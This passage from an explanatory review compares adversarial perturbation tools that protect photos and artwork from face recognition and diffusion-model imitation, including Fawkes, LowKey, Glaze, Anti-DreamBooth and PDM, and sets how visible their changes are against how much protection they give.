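A second test adds little support. It blacks out one square of the original at a time and measures the average difference from the protected image. Inside the square, this difference is the protected image's brightness, which is usually far larger than the perturbation, so the map would look much the same if the perturbation were random noise. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the maps mostly reflect lighting on smooth objects, but the same problem affects any picture.

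The samples were also small, with nine pictures for the tests inside a detection network and 42 others for the spatial and frequency tests. Martin and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could not see the perturbations.

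## Protecting faces from recognition under a DSSIM limit

Fawkes limits its perturbations to a DSSIM of 0.007, and several other groups have tested it since its release in 2020. It aims to protect users from a "tracker", who trains a face recogniser on their posted photos and then tries to identify them in unaltered images, such as security camera pictures.

### How Fawkes alters a photo

Shan and colleagues use a feature extractor and a public collection of faces, grouped by person. The process has five steps:

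1. Pick some people at random from the collection and average the features of each person's photos.
2. Measure how far each average lies from the nearest of the user's own photos. The person with the largest distance becomes the target.
3. Pair each of the user's photos with a random photo of the target.
4. Change the user's photo over 1,000 steps so that its features approach those of the target's photo, with a penalty for any DSSIM above 0.007.
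5. Post the altered photos, and remove name tags from unaltered ones where possible.

Without a target, the optimiser could push the features to extreme values that a tracker would easily spot. The random pairing in step 3 gives each photo a different pattern, which makes the patterns harder to find and remove.

Suppose a tracker trains on altered photos labelled "Alice". The recogniser then associates her name with features close to the target's. An unaltered camera picture of Alice still has her real features, so the recogniser labels it as whichever other person in the tracker's database has the most similar features. This works even if the target isn't in the database, as long as other people are. In one test, protection was 68% when the database contained only two people and over 99% when it contained more than six.

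### Protection with a shared extractor

Shan and colleagues measure protection as the share of the user's ordinary photos that the tracker's recogniser misidentifies. When the user and the tracker used the same feature extractor, protection reached 100% at DSSIM budgets above 0.005. The standard budget of 0.007 was therefore somewhat larger than needed in this case.

These tests assume that the tracker has no unaltered photos of the user. Once more than 15% of the training photos were unaltered, protection fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account with photos of someone else, perturbed so that their features match those of the user's unaltered photos. The recogniser then learns to associate those features with a different name. This kept protection above 87% when fewer than 31% of the user's photos were unaltered, but the user had to know the tracker's feature extractor.

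### The same budget on three commercial services

For a more realistic test, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 altered photos of one team member to three commercial face recognition services, then checked whether the services could identify that person in 32 unaltered photos. They computed the perturbations first with an ordinary feature extractor and then with a robust one, which they had trained on perturbed images so that small changes would affect its features less.

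| Service | Protection, ordinary extractor | Protection, robust extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The DSSIM limit restricts how much the picture changes, but protection depends on how far the features move inside the service's model. An ordinary extractor has weaknesses that other models may not share, and an optimiser can use all of the permitted change to exploit them. Shan and colleagues found that perturbations which moved a photo's features to the target in one of their own extractors moved them only slightly in another. A robust extractor has fewer such weaknesses, so the optimiser has to find changes that affect face recognisers more generally.

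Microsoft's service appears to train a model on the uploaded photos, while Amazon's compares each new photo with the stored ones and reports a match above a similarity threshold. Fawkes was not designed to counter direct comparison, which may explain some of the difference in results between the two services.

Robustness can also help the tracker. When the tracker's extractor had much more robustness training than the user's, protection fell to 64%. The user could restore it to 100% only by raising the DSSIM budget above 0.01, which made the perturbation more visible.

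### Later tests on Microsoft and Amazon

Janssen and Carton, then students in Amsterdam, repeated the Microsoft test in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (2021). They trained the service on 70 altered photos of one of them and pictures of 40 other people, then tested it on 31 ordinary photos.

| DSSIM budget | Photos identified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
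| No perturbation | 31 of 31 | 96.6% |
| 0.002 | 31 of 31 | 93.1% |
| 0.005 | 31 of 31 | 88.9% |
| 0.008 | 31 of 31 | 79.3% |

A larger budget lowered the service's confidence but never changed its answer. The original result may still have been correct, because the Fawkes team announced the same month that Microsoft had significantly changed its service and seemed to have trained the new model to resist the released version of Fawkes.

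In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes on a much larger scale and compared it with their own tool. They criticised the original commercial tests for using a database of only 50 images and for counting only the service's first answer, since police often work from a list of candidates. Their own database contained photos of 530 people, with the photos of 100 of them protected, and for Amazon they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often the services still recognised the protected people.

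| Photos in the database | Amazon, first match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes made the correct person less likely to come first, but hardly ever removed them from Amazon's list of 50.

### LowKey's LPIPS penalty

LowKey has no target person. It moves a photo's features away from where they started and subtracts a penalty for visible change. In simplified form, with x for the original photo and x′ for the altered one, it maximises

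average feature distance − 0.05 × LPIPS(x, x′)

The average covers four feature extractors, each applied to the altered photo with and without blur. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, including the blurred version makes the perturbation smoother, with fewer sharp lines.

LowKey's LPIPS term penalizes visible change but does not cap it. Any amount of change is allowed if it moves the features far enough, so the perturbation can be much stronger on one photo than on another. The comparison with Fawkes therefore does not hold visibility equal, and some of LowKey's advantage may come from larger changes.

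Using four extractors also strengthens LowKey's protection. Cherepanova and colleagues tested it on four other recognisers, which had the right person in their top 50 matches between 2.4% and 4.2% of the time. When the researchers computed the perturbation on just one extractor, this figure reached 46.4% for some pairs of models.

LowKey's protection falls quickly when visible changes are penalised more heavily. Increasing the LPIPS weight from 0.05 to 0.08 raised Amazon's top-50 recognition from 2.4% to 17.2% and Microsoft's first-match recognition from 0.1% to 5.5%. Large photos were harder to protect. In a smaller test with full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon's top 50 matches still included the right person for 32.5% of photos at LowKey's full strength, and for 59.5% when LowKey ran 20 optimisation steps instead of 50. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that fooling the best recognisers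 without visible changes may be impossible.

### Visible damage within the DSSIM budget

Shan and colleagues describe changes at a DSSIM of 0.007 as barely detectable. Others who ran the tool disagree:

- Janssen and Carton found blue spots that looked like bruises at a budget of 0.008, and a visible rectangle around the face in a dark photo.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Oriole*, applied Fawkes to 54 photos of more than three million pixels each, at a budget of 0.007. They show a boy's face with added wrinkles, shadows and purple spots, although they found the changes imperceptible on small pictures.
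- Cherepanova and colleagues noticed moustaches and lines on the nose. They call LowKey's own changes noticeable too, mostly as altered skin texture and spots.

None of these reports comes from a controlled test with observers, but the damage is consistent with SSIM's weakness on blotches and colour shifts. That weakness matters more on a large photo, where a bruise-like blotch can be much wider than an 11-pixel window. The moustaches may have a different cause. Perturbations computed on robust extractors tend to change features that people also recognise, so some could look like facial hair or creases instead of noise.

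The rectangle probably appears because Fawkes alters only the area around the face. LowKey applies its LPIPS penalty to the entire photo, and Cherepanova and colleagues say this prevents box-shaped edges.

### Differences in protection and visual cost between groups

Merino and King, in *Who Wore It Best?*, ran Fawkes on about 127,000 police photographs of African American and Caucasian men and women. They compared each altered photo with ordinary photos of the same person and measured how far the similarity scores fell using d-prime, the gap between two sets of scores relative to their spread. They measured visual disturbance with three metrics, including DISTS and VIF, which measures how much visual information survives. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, where higher numbers mean greater protection or disturbance.

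| Group | d-prime, ArcFace | d-prime, commercial recogniser | Disturbance, VIF | Disturbance, DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
| African American men | 3.13 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.055 |
| Caucasian women | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Caucasian men | 2.78 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 0.042 |

African American men had the most protection but also the most disturbance on these two metrics. Merino and King divided protection by disturbance and concluded that African Americans as a group got more protection relative to disturbance. That conclusion depends on the metric: African American men did better on this ratio than both Caucasian groups with ArcFace and VIF, but worst of all with ArcFace and DISTS.

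Merino and King also report diminishing returns with ArcFace, because protection rose less from the middle to the high setting than from low to middle. But visual disturbance also rose less, and for African American men the ratio of protection to VIF disturbance was almost the same at both settings.

In the study, the altered photo is the one being identified and the stored photos are ordinary, which isn't the situation Fawkes is designed for. A fall in similarity scores also doesn't show how many people would escape recognition. The much smaller effect on the commercial recogniser suggests the number could be low.

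### Oriole benefits from a larger budget

Chen and colleagues designed Oriole to defeat Fawkes by using the tool against its own users. The tracker needs some unaltered photos of the person and proceeds as follows:

1. Run Fawkes on each unaltered photo 20 times, with a different target person each time.
2. Train the recogniser on all the results under the user's real name, so that it associates the name with 20 different areas of the feature space.
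3. When a new photo arrives, run Fawkes on it before trying to identify it. Its features should then land in one of those areas.

At a DSSIM budget of 0.008, Oriole raised recognition from 12.0% to 87.5% on one model and from 11.1% to 76.3% on another. Recognition rose with the budget because a larger budget moves the features closer to the targets, both in training and when the new photo arrives. A user who raised the budget to withstand a robust tracker could therefore make Oriole more effective. The details of this relationship are unclear because Chen and colleagues describe budgets from 0.1 to 1, far above the 0.008 in their main test, and give a formula in which recognition falls as the budget rises.

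Oriole is less of a threat than it appears from the numbers, because it needs unaltered photos. The tracker had 50 of them in the main experiment. In the same study, ordinary training on clean photos gave over 96% accuracy, so a tracker with 50 clean photos would often do better to train on them directly. Oriole could be more useful against someone with a second account, because it avoids the features that the account is meant to confuse. Chen and colleagues argue this but report no experiment to support it.

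### Photos that users cannot update

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raise a more fundamental objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Once a tracker has copied a photo, the user can no longer change its perturbation, but the tracker can try every recogniser developed later. Switching to a better tool protects only new photos, and the old ones are still enough to identify the user.

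Their experiments used the strongest setting of each tool and averaged over 20 users, each of whom had protected all their photos:

- Fawkes 0.3, the original release, substantially reduced recognition only on the extractor it used as a surrogate. The Fawkes team had already made that extractor more robust, so robustness alone did not ensure transfer.
- Fawkes 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors on 100% of photos with its new surrogate and worked on several older recognisers. It failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier.
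- LowKey worked on MagFace but not on a version of CLIP adapted to faces, which misidentified only 16% of photos.

A user who had altered half their photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0 had almost no protection against the newer tool's surrogate, which made errors on only 6% of photos. Even one unaltered photo online greatly reduced protection.

The tracker can also train a recogniser to resist the alterations, without waiting for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public protection tools on photos of other people and trained a recogniser to give the original and altered versions similar features. Its error rate for protected users was then no higher than for everyone else. They also trained a detector that identified altered photos with 99.8% accuracy at the tools' strongest settings.

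The experiments used neatly cropped faces and only one protected user at a time, which may have made recognition easier, but the central argument doesn't depend on those conditions. Shan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that future methods could expose photos protected today. A higher DSSIM budget would help only if the user chose it before posting and it was large enough to protect against every later recogniser.

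Fawkes 1.0 was also meant to make the changes less visible, though it is unclear by how much. The release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) list a new ArcFace-based extractor, random selection between models and minor tweaks to "minimize image perturbations", but no new DSSIM budget or before-and-after comparison. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the tool was still available in early 2026 and describes its effect on current systems as uncertain.

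### One perturbation for all of a person's photos

Fawkes and LowKey run a new optimisation for every photo. FaceCloak, which Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, computes one perturbation per person and adds it to all their photos. An image generator uses a single picture of the person to make eight synthetic ones with different poses, expressions and lighting. The optimiser then looks for one perturbation that moves the features of all eight towards those of the least similar face in a database and away from those of the most similar one.

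FaceCloak uses an L-infinity bound instead of a DSSIM limit. Most pixels may change by up to 8/255, but those around the eyes, nose and mouth, and those in areas of fine detail, may change by up to 32/255. In the tests, the altered photo is the one someone tries to identify, as when a stranger looks up a picture found online. The photo counts as protected if its closest match in the database is someone else.

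On one dataset of 500 people, FaceCloak protected 86.8% of photos on average, compared with 79.4% for the best earlier method of this kind. Much of this gain came from allowing larger changes around the facial features. Without any of its methods for concentrating the perturbation, FaceCloak protected only 76.6%, less than the earlier method. But on a dataset of celebrities, this plain version protected 81.0%, compared with 65.9% for the earlier method.

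Yahn and colleagues also compared FaceCloak with methods that compute a new change for every photo, this time with a general bound of 12/255. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average protection | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (pixel changes) | 46.8% | 0.92 | 33.2 dB | 0.18 |
| SD4Privacy (uses an image generator) | 68.7% | 0.81 | 27.0 dB | 0.12 |
| DiffAM (adds make-up) | 75.6% | 0.88 | 20.1 dB | 0.14 |
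| Adv-CPG (generates a portrait) | 79.3% | 0.86 | 29.9 dB | 0.44 |
| FaceCloak | 82.9% | 0.81 | 32.6 dB | 0.13 |

FaceCloak scores well on LPIPS but poorly on SSIM. Its SSIM of 0.81 equals a DSSIM of 0.095, nearly 14 times the Fawkes limit, though this comparison is rough because SSIM implementations differ. With a tighter limit on pixel changes that kept SSIM at 0.95, protection was still close to 70% on models other than the surrogate. An SSIM of 0.95 equals a DSSIM of 0.025, which is still more than three times the Fawkes limit. Yahn and colleagues assessed visibility with metrics and example pictures and did not test it on human observers.

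Reusing one perturbation across a person's photos saves computation, but anyone who obtains an original photo and its protected copy can subtract one from the other, recover most of the pattern, and remove it from the person's other photos. The objection about later recognisers also applies here, because a posted photo keeps the same perturbation while search tools improve. The FaceCloak tests used only recognisers with designs published by 2021.

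## Protecting artwork and portraits from diffusion models

Fawkes succeeds if a recogniser misidentifies a face, whereas protection against image generators aims to stop a model from learning what a face or an artist's style looks like.

Training a diffusion model involves adding known random noise to a picture, having the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and a caption, and adjusting the model to reduce the squared error. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues) describes how the fine-tuning method DreamBooth repeats this on a few photos of one person. Each photo has a caption such as "a photo of sks person", so the model learns to associate the rare word "sks" with that face. DreamBooth also trains on the original model's own pictures of people in general, which keeps the model from overfitting to the few photos. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves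 the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Copying a style works the same way, with the artist's name in the caption. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 artworks and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tune on a single artwork.

### How Glaze targets style

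Shan and colleagues first tried to adapt Fawkes to artwork. They gave it an image generator's feature extractor, replaced its DSSIM limit with an LPIPS limit, and used a random picture by another artist as the target. Only 41.0% of the artists who rated the results considered the protection successful, and adapted versions of LowKey and PhotoGuard did worse.

This is probably because a face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, while a generator's features must contain enough to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, positions and colours. Moving all of the generator's features towards an unrelated picture uses most of the perturbation budget on things that have little to do with style.

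Glaze therefore uses a target that differs from the original mainly in style:

1. Average the features of the artist's works and compare them with the averages for 1,119 candidate styles. Pick a style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance.
2. Use Stable Diffusion to repaint the artwork in that style while keeping its subject and layout.
3. Change the original over 500 steps so that its features approach those of the repainted version, with a penalty for exceeding the LPIPS budget.

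With x for the artwork, δ for the perturbation, x_T for the repainted version, Φ for the feature extractor, p for the budget and α for the penalty's weight, step 3 minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

Style transfer may alter more than style, but a captioning program still described the protected pictures correctly, which suggests their content features changed little.

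A perturbation can protect an artwork even if the features don't reach the target, because a generator's output changes gradually as the features shift. A partial shift produces a blend of two styles, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, which would be of little use to an imitator. A face recogniser, by contrast, gives the same name until the features cross a boundary, so a small shift may achieve nothing.

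### Artists' ratings at different budgets

To measure protection, Shan and colleagues showed artists four imitations next to four of the original artist's works and asked them to rate the protection's success on a five-point scale, counting the top two ratings as success. As an automatic check, they also used CLIP to predict each imitation's three most likely genres and recorded how often the original genre was not among them.

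| LPIPS budget | Artists who rated protection successful | Original genre missing |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

1,156 artists saw pairs of original and protected artworks and said how willing they would be to post the protected version on their own website. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, 94.3% were willing or very willing. That share was just over 92% at 0.05 and 32.8% at 0.2.

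Quadrupling the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the rate of successful protection by about three percentage points but lowers the share of artists willing to post the protected work by about 60 points. If both rates apply to the same group of 100 artists, about 92 would post protected work at 0.05, and 86 would be successfully protected. At 0.2, the strongest setting, the fewest artists would be protected, about 32, because only about 33 would post the work.

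These results support a budget of 0.05 over larger ones, but they don't show that 0.05 is the smallest budget that works. Protection rises from 4.6% at a budget of 0 to 93.3% at 0.05, and the reported ratings don't cover any budget in between.

Artists may also be willing to post an image even when they can see the changes. Shan and colleagues describe the changes at 0.2 as clearly visible, yet almost a third of artists accepted them. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or low resolution to protect their work, and some said they would give up some image quality to keep their style from being copied. Artists who worry less about imitation might tolerate less change to their images.

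The ratings of protection also have a weakness, because artists could count any poor imitation as successful protection. With DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator than Stable Diffusion, they rated protection successful in about 30% of cases even when the artwork had no perturbation. The same baseline was 4.6% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the results for that model are more convincing.

Glaze also worked in harder conditions. Ratings were still favourable at least 90% of the time when the imitator had a different feature extractor, 87.2% when only a quarter of the artist's training pictures were perturbed, and about 92% on a commercial imitation service whose model the researchers did not know. All these results date from 2023 and apply to imitators who train on the pictures as posted.

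They also apply only to imitating a single artist. Nightshade targets models trained on many scraped images, and Kang and colleagues treat this as a different threat. A perturbation budget that suits Glaze may therefore be too small or unnecessarily large for Nightshade.

### Tools with an L-infinity bound

PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth use an L-infinity bound instead of an LPIPS limit, but they differ in what they optimise within it. In the versions that Park and colleagues tested:

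- PhotoGuard moves the generator's internal encoding of the picture towards that of a fixed target image.
- AdvDM increases the model's error when it predicts noise, without a target.
- Mist combines the two.
- Anti-DreamBooth also increases the prediction error, but on a surrogate that it keeps fine-tuning.

Like Xu and colleagues' method, Anti-DreamBooth simulates the imitator's training. In each round, it copies the surrogate, fine-tunes the copy on clean photos of the person, and uses that copy to update the perturbation. It then fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.

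Le and colleagues tested this method at five bounds. They used a face recogniser to measure how similar the generated faces were to the person's real photos, and counted how often a detector found no face.

| Bound | LPIPS of protected photos | Face similarity | No face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 0.63 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 8% |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 44% |
| 0.05 (default) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 63% |
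| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 80% |

Face similarity keeps falling across the whole range, whereas the artists' ratings of Glaze hardly improve above an LPIPS of 0.05. This may be partly because the share of artists who rate the protection "successful" can't rise much once nearly all of them do, while a similarity score can still fall after the face has become hard to recognise.

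At the default bound, 40 participants also looked at six generated pictures for each of 50 identities and counted how many had good quality and how many showed the right person. Protection reduced the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42. The average number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16, so about one picture in five still did.

Including unprotected photos in the training set weakened the effect considerably. With four training photos, face similarity was 0.33 when all were perturbed, 0.43 when one was clean, 0.53 when two were clean, and 0.61 when three were clean, which is almost the same as with no protection.

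These bounds are easy to misread because their size depends on the pixel scale. Park and colleagues give the tools' step sizes for pixel values from −1 to 1, and their bound of 12/255 probably uses that scale too. If so, it allows a change of only six levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 12 levels would give a PSNR of 26.6 dB, and changing every value by six would give 32.6 dB. Their protected pictures measured between 33.2 and 35.6 dB, which fits the smaller change better. The results of Le and colleagues follow the same pattern, so their default bound of 0.05 is probably also about six levels.

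### Equal visibility, unequal protection

In their November 2026 comparison, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected pictures of 20 people and by 20 artists, with four pictures for each. They scored faces by multiplying the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the average similarity to the real person. They scored artworks by how closely the generated pictures matched the artist's style. Lower scores mean stronger protection in both cases.

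| Tool | Faces, LPIPS | Faces, identity score | Artworks, LPIPS | Artworks, style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 | – | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvDM | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| PDM | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| PDM, reduced strength | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.207 |

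PhotoGuard and AdvDM changed the face photos by nearly the same amount, as measured by LPIPS, but the identity score was more than twice as high with AdvDM. AdvDM changed artworks more than PhotoGuard did but barely reduced the style similarity. Another tool, SDS, had the lowest LPIPS on faces, at 0.174, but its identity score of 0.498 was worse than with no protection.

PDM is the researchers' own perturbation generator. At full strength, it changes the face photos slightly more than the other tools in the table do. Reducing its strength brings its LPIPS below theirs and still gives an identity score of 0.084, so extra visibility doesn't explain its lead on faces. The comparison on artworks is less clear because the reduced version has a slightly higher LPIPS than PhotoGuard and a smaller advantage.

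All these changes are large by the standards of Glaze's artists. The artworks have LPIPS scores two to three times Glaze's standard budget, though the comparison is rough because LPIPS versions differ.

### Why the loss function matters

Within a given budget, the loss function sets the optimiser's objective. Park and colleagues explain the differences between tools using the residual, r, the noise the model predicts minus the noise the program added. Fine-tuning trains the model to reduce ‖r‖², the residual's squared length.

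AdvDM lengthens the residual in whichever direction is easiest, and that direction differs from picture to picture. According to an earlier explanation that Park and colleagues adopt, this weakens the protection. On this account, the fine-tuned model learns a correction for the errors in its training pictures and applies it to everything it generates, so it learns one consistent distortion only if all the errors point the same way.

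PDM's loss therefore pushes every picture's residual in one fixed direction. With t for the average residual of a chosen target image, it minimises

loss = −⟨r, t⟩ / ‖t‖

The expression ⟨r, t⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two residuals and adds up the results, so the loss falls as r extends further along t. A more obvious choice would be to minimise the squared distance between the residuals:

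‖r − t‖² = ‖r‖² − 2⟨r, t⟩ + ‖t‖²

In the squared distance, the middle term pushes r along t as intended, but the first term favors a shorter residual, which is also the goal of the imitator's training. If t has length 40 and r already extends 50 in the same direction, the squared distance pulls r back to 40, while PDM's loss keeps pushing it outwards.

Park and colleagues compared the two losses using the same target and PGD procedure. The table shows identity scores for ten people. The score without protection was 0.406.

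| Bound | Squared distance | PDM's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.434 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 0.464 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 0.457 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 0.360 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 0.316 | 0.035 |

The squared distance at 16/255 protects only slightly better than PDM's loss at 4/255. At 8/255 and below, the squared distance makes imitations slightly more faithful than they would be without protection, so it visibly changes the photo without protecting it.

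Neither a long residual nor a shared direction is enough alone. At 12/255, the AdvDM objective produced the longest residual in the comparison, but the identity score was still 0.346. Pushing every picture in the same direction, but taking that direction from the target image's encoding instead of its residual, gave 0.247. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show why the target's residual gives a much better direction than its encoding.

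Even with a good loss function, protection depends on the surrogate model. In one test, the tools perturbed photos using Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an imitator then fine-tuned the larger SDXL model on them. PDM's identity score was 0.461, compared with 0.662 for unprotected photos. The five other tools scored between 0.685 and 0.701, so they altered the photos without protecting them.

### Rankings that change between tests

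Another comparison at similar visibility gives a different ranking. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools whose protected photos all had a PSNR between 34.5 and 35.3 dB. The table shows how similar the generated faces were to the real person for two collections of photos.

| Tool | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Mist | 0.516 | 0.268 |
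| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.452 | 0.300 |
| DisDiff | 0.241 | 0.362 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.425 | 0.318 |
| DLADiff | 0.096 | 0.263 |

DisDiff, which disrupts how the model connects words to parts of the picture, is second best on one dataset and worst on the other. DLADiff leads by a wide margin on CelebA-HQ but is almost level with Mist on VGGFace2. DLADiff also adds a second layer of changes to the face alone, and larger changes there could go undetected when PSNR is measured over the whole photo.

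Mist and Anti-DreamBooth rank in opposite order in two studies that both used CelebA-HQ. Park and colleagues measured a face similarity of 0.177 with Mist and 0.325 with Anti-DreamBooth, while Jia and colleagues measured 0.516 with Mist and 0.452 with Anti-DreamBooth. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different fine-tuning methods, and the tools' settings may also have differed.

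The wording of the prompt also matters. When Jia and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model for "a dslr portrait" instead of "a photo", the similarity score was only 0.364 for unprotected CelebA-HQ photos, compared with 0.368 for photos protected by Mist and 0.264 for those protected by DLADiff. The gap between the two tools was much smaller than with "a photo".

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (July 2025) compared eight tools at several perturbation bounds. For each of 50 people, the study fine-tuned a model on four protected photos. In the table, LPIPS measures how visible the changes were, and FID measures how far the generated pictures were from real photos. A higher FID means stronger protection, and the FID without protection was 199.9. ASPL and FSMG are two versions of Anti-DreamBooth; ASPL keeps updating its surrogate model, while FSMG uses a fixed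 one.

| Tool | LPIPS at 4/255 | FID at 4/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.080 | 269.8 | 0.430 | 403.4 |
| ASPL | 0.121 | 289.0 | 0.463 | 416.7 |
| FSMG | 0.120 | 279.6 | 0.412 | 362.4 |
| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 274.5 | 0.444 | 448.9 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 284.9 | 0.430 | 438.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.068 | 265.9 | 0.433 | 422.4 |
| SDS | 0.071 | 277.2 | 0.447 | 442.5 |
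| SimAC | 0.089 | 323.9 | 0.389 | 392.9 |

Every tool protects better at a bound of 16/255 than at 4/255, but the size of the improvement varies widely. SimAC, which concentrates on selected stages of the noise-removal process, has the strongest protection at 4/255 but the second weakest at 16/255. MetaCloak, which uses several surrogates, rises from third weakest at 4/255 to strongest at 16/255. At 4/255, MetaCloak's changes have about half the LPIPS of ASPL's, even though both tools have the same limit on pixel changes.

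At 4/255, five of the other seven tools have a lower LPIPS than SimAC, so the study's figures don't support its claim that SimAC is especially inconspicuous at low budgets. SimAC has an advantage in LPIPS only at 16/255, where all eight tools make large changes.

FID also measures only part of protection. At 16/255, PhotoGuard has a slightly higher FID than ASPL, meaning its generated images are less like the real photos, but they score higher on a separate measure of picture quality (1.81, against 1.00 for ASPL, which is close to the bottom of that scale). FID scores are hard to compare between papers too, because, as Jia and colleagues point out, computing FID separately for each person, with few pictures, gives higher values than pooling everyone's pictures.

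### Generators that need no fine-tuning

Some newer methods copy a face from one photo without changing the generator's weights. They use a face recogniser to extract features from the photo, then feed those features into the generator. Tools that interfere with fine-tuning have little effect on these methods because they don't fine-tune the generator.

Jia and colleagues tested four earlier tools against two methods, IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID. The face recogniser gave the original and protected photos a similarity of at least 0.95, treating them as practically the same face. Faces that InstantID generated from the protected photos had a similarity of about 0.61 to the real person. DLADiff's second layer of changes targets the recogniser directly and reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.06. This layer has a bound of 11/255, on top of the first layer's 7/255, so protecting against both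 kinds of copying can require larger changes to the photo.

### Setting the strength for each artwork

The same tool at the same strength can protect one artwork well and another hardly at all, a difference hidden by averages. Kang and colleagues studied this with six tools at nine strengths from 2/255 to 18/255. They applied all 54 combinations to 300 artworks and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each protected picture separately.

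They measured protection on a scale from 0 to 1:

protection = (S_original − S_protected) / (S_original − S_base)

Each S measures how similar generated pictures are to the artwork's style. S_original comes from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected artwork, S_protected from a model fine-tuned on the protected version, and S_base from a model with no fine-tuning. If these similarities are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, protection is 0.5, because the perturbation removed half of the similarity that fine-tuning would have added. Protection values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

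Five raters looked at imitations across the range of scores to decide how much protection is enough. Each picked the score at which about half of the pictures no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use. For CSD, the main measure of style similarity, the median choice was 0.40, but choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, so this threshold is a rough standard.

Differences in how visible the perturbations are explain little of the variation in protection between artworks. When Kang and colleagues compared all artworks at an LPIPS of 0.10, the protection score had a standard deviation of 0.195, compared with only 0.114 across repeated fine-tuning runs on the same artwork. Two pictures with similar texture and LPIPS, protected by the same tool, had scores of 0.95 and 0.02. A perturbation with a given LPIPS may therefore affect a diffusion model's training a great deal or very little.

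Artworks with complex texture were harder to protect, with an average score 0.17 lower in the most complex quarter than in the simplest. Texture also hides changes best in these pictures. When the researchers used the same tool and strength on every artwork, the average LPIPS was 0.207 on the easier half and 0.093 on the harder half, so the pictures that needed the least protection had the most visible changes. Texture doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because a collection with many flat designs and modern digital images was the hardest of the study's three collections to protect, even after the researchers accounted for texture.

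Their method, PATINA, predicts the protection score before anyone fine-tunes a model:

1. Measure the original artwork's texture, colour and frequency content, and how the generator's encoder responds to it.
2. Make a trial version with AdvDM at 8/255 for 50 steps. Record how the optimisation progressed and how unmodified models respond to the result.
3. Use these measurements to predict the score for all 54 combinations.
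4. Choose the weakest strength whose predicted score reaches the required level. If several tools qualify at that strength, choose the one with the highest prediction.
5. Warn the artist if no combination is likely to be enough.

One trial is enough because an artwork that is hard to protect with one tool tends to be hard to protect with the others. The whole procedure takes about 28% of the computation of one fine-tuning run, while testing every combination directly would take about 72 runs. PATINA's typical error in predicting the CSD score was 0.166. The error was 0.213 when assuming that every artwork gets the average protection, 0.191 when using a difficulty estimate from Impasto, and 0.153 when fine-tuning once and using that result as the prediction.

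Kang and colleagues then compared three ways to set the strength, adjusting each to an average LPIPS of 0.15. The first two columns of results show how many artworks fell below the raters' threshold for CSD.

| Strategy | All artworks | Hardest quarter | Average LPIPS for 90% to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool and strength for all | 17.8% | 48.4% | 0.225 |
| One LPIPS cap for all | 7.6% | 9.9% | 0.135 |
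| PATINA | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.110 |

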